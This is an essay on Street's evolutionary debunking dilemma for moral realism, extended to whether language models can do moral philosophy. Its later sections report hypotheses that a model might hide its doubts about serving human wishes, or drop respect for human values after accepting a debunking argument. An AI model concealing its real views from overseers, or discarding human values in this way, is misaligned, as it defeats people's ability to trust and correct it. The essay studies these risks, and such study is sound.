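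The fourth premise is a comparison of two explanations of why moral judgements helped our ancestors. On the *tracking account*, our ancestors did better because they recognised moral truths. On the *adaptive link account*, their judgements helped by prompting useful responses to situations, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. For example, someone who thinks that favours deserve to be returned will cooperate, which helps them whether or not the thought is true.

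Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it assumes less and explains more clearly how the judgements helped. Failing to notice a predator can get someone killed, but failing to notice an independent moral truth carries no such danger. This is the survival-value objection applied to morality. The adaptive link account also explains tendencies that many people now consider mistaken, such as favouring one's own group, which the tracking account cannot explain by appealing to their truth. A few philosophers still defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

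Some realists try to avoid the problem by identifying moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what makes people flourish. Natural facts can affect survival, so selection could have favoured recognising them. Street replies that we would still have to use the same suspect judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones.

### Is moral knowledge a by-product?

A realist could also explain accurate moral beliefs as a by-product. Nobody thinks selection favoured skill at astrophysics, but people can do it because they have other abilities that were useful. Perhaps they can recognise moral truths for a similar reason.

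Street asks how the original ability was related to moral truth. If it was unrelated, she thinks it would be incredible for an ability as specialised as grasping moral truth to appear by accident, just as it would be incredible for the human eye to appear as a side effect of something else. If it was related, the original ability must have included some basic grasp of moral truth, and the realist has to explain where that came from.

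The comparison with the eye assumes that recognising moral truths takes a specialised faculty. A realist who thinks general intelligence is enough can reject that assumption, but they still need to explain how people came to have accurate moral premises to reason from.

### Replies that appeal to a third factor

The realist has to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths when neither causes the other. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, considers this the strongest form of the challenge and answers it with a "pre-established harmony". Some third factor might explain both the truths and our beliefs about them, just as two clocks may show the same time because one person set them both.

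Enoch's third factor is survival, which he assumes is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that promoted survival. If he is right, those beliefs tended to favour things that really were good, even though the moral facts never influenced anyone. People could then use reflection to correct and extend this roughly accurate starting point.

Erik Wielenberg proposed a similar reply in the same year, with mental faculties as the third factor. On his view, any creature able to think that it has rights has the faculties that give it rights. So a creature that believes it has rights is correct about that, regardless of why selection favoured the belief.

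Critics object that both replies assume part of what is in question. "Survival is good" is the sort of belief that selection would have produced whether or not it was true. De Cruz (2019), in *Animal cognition, species invariantism and mathematical realism*, recalls Darwin's suggestion that if humans had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher in that society could argue that the hive's survival is good, that selection favoured beliefs promoting it, and that those beliefs are therefore mostly true. If her morality really contradicts ours, at least one of the two is wrong, yet each side can explain its own reliability equally well.

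A realist might deny the contradiction. As De Cruz notes, nests rather than individual workers might have rights in such a society. A more general defence is that no one can show that a way of forming beliefs is reliable without trusting some of the beliefs it produces. When Street explains why animals can detect fires and predators, she assumes that fires and predators exist, which people know through their senses.

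This defence works against anyone who demands a proof of morality from wholly non-moral premises. But the senses have an advantage over moral judgement, because a person who misjudges where a cliff ends may fall off it, whereas a society can live by false values for centuries without any comparable failure. Third-factor replies therefore show how realism could be true and our moral beliefs mostly accurate in spite of evolution, but they don't give someone who doubts those beliefs any new reason to trust them. Carruthers similarly conceded that selection could have made us right about numbers without our being able to tell.

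### Does mathematics fare better?

Clarke-Doane's *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) argues that evolution poses an equally serious challenge to realism about morality and realism about mathematics. Many philosophers have thought that it threatens only the former, since false beliefs about quantities would have been dangerous.

In a later chapter, *Debunking Arguments*, Clarke-Doane traces the apparent difference to two confusions. One is mistaking truths of logic for truths of arithmetic, when logic is enough to describe his two lions. The other is confusing justification with reliability. We might be justified in believing arithmetic because science cannot do without it, but that wouldn't explain why our beliefs about numbers match the facts about them.

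De Cruz thinks mathematics does have an advantage, which she explains using two challenges that Hallvard Lillehammer distinguished in 2010. According to the *contingency challenge*, we would have held different beliefs if our history had been different, even if the facts had been the same. According to the *inflexibility challenge*, we would have held the same beliefs even if the facts had been different. Darwin's bees suggest that our morality is highly contingent.

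Beliefs about quantity seem to depend much less on the peculiarities of human evolution. In one experiment, researchers trained honeybees to find food at a particular landmark in a tunnel. They varied the distances so that the bees had to rely on the number of landmarks. The bees were very accurate up to the third landmark and more erratic at the fourth and fifth. Salamanders chose two flies over one and three over two, but had no preference between three and four. Human infants have a similar limit. De Cruz argues that several groups of animals evolved such abilities separately.

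This is good evidence about small collections of flies and landmarks, which behave the same way for every species, whereas the best way to treat a brother depends on how a species lives and breeds. But the evidence doesn't show that the animals' abilities concern abstract numbers, and it doesn't extend to advanced mathematics. De Cruz reports that Clarke-Doane doubts whether realists can show that we could not easily have accepted different axioms for set theory, the theory of collections that underlies most of mathematics. Mathematicians disagree even about basic claims. Edward Nelson, for example, rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor.

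Clarke-Doane even suggests that such disagreement leaves realists about mathematics worse off than realists about morality. A moral realist can blame moral disagreement on religion or upbringing, but these are unlikely to explain why two mathematicians disagree about sets. So elementary arithmetic does better than morality against the contingency challenge, but it is much less clear that mathematics as a whole does.

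### If there is no independent truth to miss

Street's own solution is that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things. In *constructivism*, her example of such a view, whether a person has a reason to do something depends on what they would judge after making their values agree as well as possible with one another and with the facts (*reflective equilibrium*). Selection gave people many of the attitudes they start from, and moral truth depends on those attitudes, so it is no coincidence that people's attitudes match moral truth.

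People can still be wrong on this view. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if they would give up that judgement after reflecting fully. But many people find it hard to accept that someone who would keep the judgement is not mistaken, and that neither are Darwin's bees if they would go on approving of killing their brothers.

Realists often answer with the example of pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies that pain includes an attitude toward the sensation. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. She thinks that if they came to enjoy it, the sensation alone would give them no reason to stop it. Her reply is persuasive about a person's own pain. It does less to explain why one person's pain should matter to another who doesn't care about it, a question Street deliberately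 leaves aside.

Giving up realism may not fully remove the problem. The claim that moral truths depend on our attitudes is itself about the nature of morality, and its supporters presumably think it would be true even if nobody believed it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, point out that one could make a debunking argument against this claim too.

### The same dilemma for a language model

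Street says that her dilemma arises not just for evolution but for any cause that strongly influences value judgements, provided that the best explanation of those judgements doesn't involve independent moral truths. Training a language model seems to meet both conditions. A model condemns cruelty because it learned to predict text in which people condemn it, and because raters and developers preferred answers that condemned it too.

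Moral truth could enter this explanation only through those people, so the model's accuracy depends on theirs. A realist therefore has to answer Street's challenge about humans before applying it to a model, and then has to consider what training added. For instance, raters may have rewarded answers that flattered their own moral opinions.

If moral truth depends on what people would accept after reflection, as some antirealists hold, a model needs to be right about human psychology to be right about morality. That would be difficult, because nobody has reflected fully and different people might end up with different values. But people write a great deal that reveals their values, so the training text would at least contain some evidence of what they would accept.

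### The argument from human knowledge

Some writers are more optimistic. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives odds of about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The main argument runs as follows:

1. People know many things that nobody can directly verify.
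2. Evolution did not select people for philosophical knowledge. It gave them general intelligence and some intuitions because these helped them to reproduce, and philosophical ability was the eventual result.
3. Developers could reproduce whatever makes such knowledge possible, and they could aim at philosophical ability more directly than evolution did.
4. AI systems could therefore become at least as good at philosophy as people are, and probably better.

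The essay's examples of such knowledge include that stars continue to exist after they pass out of the visible universe, and that the universe is not five minutes old. It also includes philosophical conclusions, such as that logical positivism is false. (Logical positivists held, roughly, that a claim about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it.)

Street's dilemma mainly challenges the first step. If her argument succeeds, people don't know any independent moral truths, so there is no such ability to reproduce. In reply to a similar worry, Bentham's Bulldog argues that attitudes can't settle every philosophical question. Whether God exists, for example, doesn't depend on what people value. That is a fair point, but philosophers disagree about God too, so the example doesn't show that people know the answer.

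The example of the stars also does little to show that we could know a moral truth that has no effects. A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought argues that people are confident about the stars because of extensively tested laws of physics. Those laws imply that the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things move away from us and how fast light travels. A belief about unseen stars therefore applies well-tested laws to a case that no one has tested.

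The essay considers whether a system might need to feel pain to understand that pain is bad. Models have already learned from people that pointless suffering is bad, and developers might be able to build conscious systems if consciousness turned out to be necessary. But learning from people doesn't help much with new moral questions, because a model that has only learned what people say about suffering may be no better at answering them than people are.

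### Training judges of philosophy

People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and one of the essay's proposals relies on this. Human philosophers would grade a model on the quality of its reasoning, ignoring whether they agreed with its conclusions, until it was somewhat better at philosophy than they were. That model would then grade the next one, and so on.

The plan depends on every judge being able to recognise reasoning better than its own. Even then, a perfect argument from a false premise leads to error, and the best possible follower of Kant might reason just as well as the best possible utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this and suggests training several models separately and trusting the conclusions they agree on. But agreement is weak evidence here, as it was for models' reports about consciousness, because most large models learn from much the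 same human writing.

### Choosing methods by their results elsewhere

A second proposal would choose methods of reasoning by how well they work where people can check the answers. The essay credits the idea to Carl Shulman and calls it arguably the most promising. Developers would train many highly capable systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general policies for forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would compare the systems' results in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the most successful systems philosophical questions.

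The essay itself raises the objection that methods that work well on checkable questions may work badly on others. Suppose two systems make equally accurate forecasts and prove the same theorems, but disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to save five by transplanting the organs. The first rejects any moral theory that permits this, while the second accepts a simple theory that permits it and gives up the intuition that it is wrong. The tests don't favour either system, because neither policy about moral intuitions affected a forecast or a proof.

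The tests might also favour the wrong policy. Simple theories often do well in physics, and a system selected for trusting them might prefer simple theories in ethics too. That would be a mistake if the moral truth is complicated, just as a learner that prefers simple rules does badly when the true rule has exceptions.

The essay replies that if excellent reasoning in other areas does not lead to good philosophy, it is hard to see what could assure us that a system had found the right answers. The commenter at Forethought who raised this objection doubts that developers have to rely so heavily on results in other areas, since they could also ask whether a system's philosophical principles seem plausible in themselves. Another suggestion in the discussion was to test the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are confident about. This would improve the plan, but the test would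 measure agreement with human convictions, and Street's dilemma applies to those too.

### Tests on Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem shows how hard it is to score philosophical reasoning. In it, you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very good predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

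If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both receive an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. *Evidential decision theory* recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the million is there. *Causal decision theory* recommends taking both, because the choice can no longer affect what is in the closed box, and whatever that box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more.

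In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about problems of this kind. Some had answers that all decision theorists would accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. Others were questions that decision theorists disagree about. The models' attitudes varied a great deal, but models that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential decision theory more on the second.

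This correlation may arise because better reasoners approach the truth, or because more capable models have absorbed more of what particular groups of people write about the problem. A correlation across the models of 2024 is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Answers to the first kind of question can show that a model understands the theories, but not that it has chosen the right one.

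Running the game with real money would not settle the dispute either, because both sides already agree that people who take one box usually end up richer. Defenders of causal decision theory say the predictor is rewarding irrational people, so developers who rewarded a model for its winnings would be taking a side. Shulman's plan could face the same difficulty, because even where results are easy to measure, people may disagree about whether they measure good reasoning.

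Informal assessments of models as philosophers have the same weakness. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students but above most undergraduates, based on the quality of their arguments rather than how often their conclusions are true.

### Extending human concepts to new cases

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, sets a more modest aim in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks philosophers, among other things, work out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. They propose a general account of knowledge or right action, test it on unusual examples, and adjust the account or their intuitions until the two fit.

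Carlsmith compares extending morality to new cases with generalisation in machine learning. Everyday cases are like training data, and it may be unclear how to go beyond them. For example, people who ask whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable may find several ways to extend their existing morality, none of them objectively correct, and may still care which one an AI system uses. Carlsmith therefore uses "human-like" philosophy to mean the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense.

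His main example is manipulation. A very capable system might be able to predict and influence people far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser. It would constantly face cases that our present idea of manipulation doesn't cover. Asking people what they want might not help, because the system might know that they would say yes to one wording of the question and no to another.

Carlsmith separates the *capability* to do human-like philosophy from the *disposition* to do it. He expects the capability to come eventually without special effort, since a system better than people at everything would be better at this too. Such a system would know how people would extend their concepts to a new case, but it might not act on that knowledge. Training the disposition is difficult because ethical judgments can never be checked against events the way forecasts can. He still thinks the capability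 is worth investing in, because people may need it before such advanced systems exist.

Capability looks like the easier part mainly because Carlsmith defines the goal as what people would endorse on reflection. That is a fact about people, so a system that models people well could learn a lot about it. But if there are moral truths independent of what people would endorse, a system could predict people's conclusions perfectly and still be wrong about morality, because people might be mistaken even after reflection. His argument gives no reason to expect a system to find those truths.

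Carlsmith also denies that people must solve all of philosophy before building advanced AI. Systems don't need a sophisticated theory to recognise that killing everyone or lying about their motives is unacceptable to people. He suggests that developers first build systems that avoid such obvious wrongs, then use them to help with harder questions. But developers may need to answer questions about manipulation before building those first systems, which might already be in a position to manipulate the people working with them.

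### Could alignment training distort philosophical reasoning?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, is less confident that the capability will arrive in time. In an interview for Forethought, he discusses whether leading AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that no program can check philosophy during training the way it can check code or a formal proof. Dai also worries that models might seem better at philosophy without improving enough, so that people would trust them too early.

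He has also argued that training a model to share human aims may make it worse at philosophy. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about them for now. But a model that takes this uncertainty seriously cannot be sure it should serve human wishes. If there is an objective morality, for example, it might sometimes require something else. Training that rewards firm loyalty to people would discourage the reasoning that raises this doubt.

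Dai suggests several possible results. A model might adopt strong antirealism because that view fits best with loyalty to people. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values. Or it might keep its doubts but learn to hide them, which would make its answers about ethics dishonest.

Dai's argument assumes that a model's philosophical beliefs can affect its aims and that training rewards certainty. The second assumption is questionable. A judge can apply a law while doubting that it is just, and developers could reward a model for following instructions while letting it say that it is unsure about morality. They might also use one system to study philosophy and another to carry out instructions. Dai is predicting what training does to a model's reasoning, and the argument would be much stronger with an experiment comparing models before and after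 such training.

### What a debunking argument might do to an AI's values

Dale and Saad consider the opposite danger, that a system might follow a philosophical argument too readily. They adapt Richard Joyce's example in which you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. After the discovery, you no longer have a good reason to hold the belief, although it could still be true. A debunking argument applies the same reasoning to beliefs produced by natural selection.

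Some of these arguments apply to all moral beliefs, and others to only a few. For example, philosophers have argued that selection undermines our preference for our own interests, our desire for retribution and our belief that humans matter more than other animals. A system that accepted the last of these arguments might give less weight to human interests. It might then notice that loyalty to friends and family also comes from a tendency to favour one's own group, and discard that loyalty too. A system that accepted an argument against all moral beliefs could lose its reason for respecting any human values. Even an unsound argument could have these effects if the system found it convincing.

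Dale and Saad find problems with each simple remedy. Developers could remove debunking arguments from the training data, but the premises are scattered through writing about evolution and knowledge, and a capable system could reconstruct the arguments from them. It might also notice the gap and infer that someone had hidden a good reason to change its values. If developers trained it to resist all such arguments, it would ignore the good ones too. Training it to accept only the good ones would require examples with agreed answers, but experts disagree about which debunking arguments succeed.

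A system that takes the origins of beliefs seriously might also question its own training, because people chose its values, evolution shaped those people, and people often influence others for reasons unrelated to truth.

Dale and Saad think it safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, because a bad change could make a safe system dangerous, while a good change would not by itself make a dangerous system safe. They therefore suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a test, developers might give three versions of GPT-4 different moral theories and show them invented evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent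 it.

The parliament would make sudden changes less likely, but it would also block good changes that only some members understood. Dale and Saad accept that the method suits only situations where doing nothing for a while is fairly safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. Another weakness of the proposed test is that three versions of one model share most of their training, so an argument that persuaded one might persuade the other two despite their different instructions.
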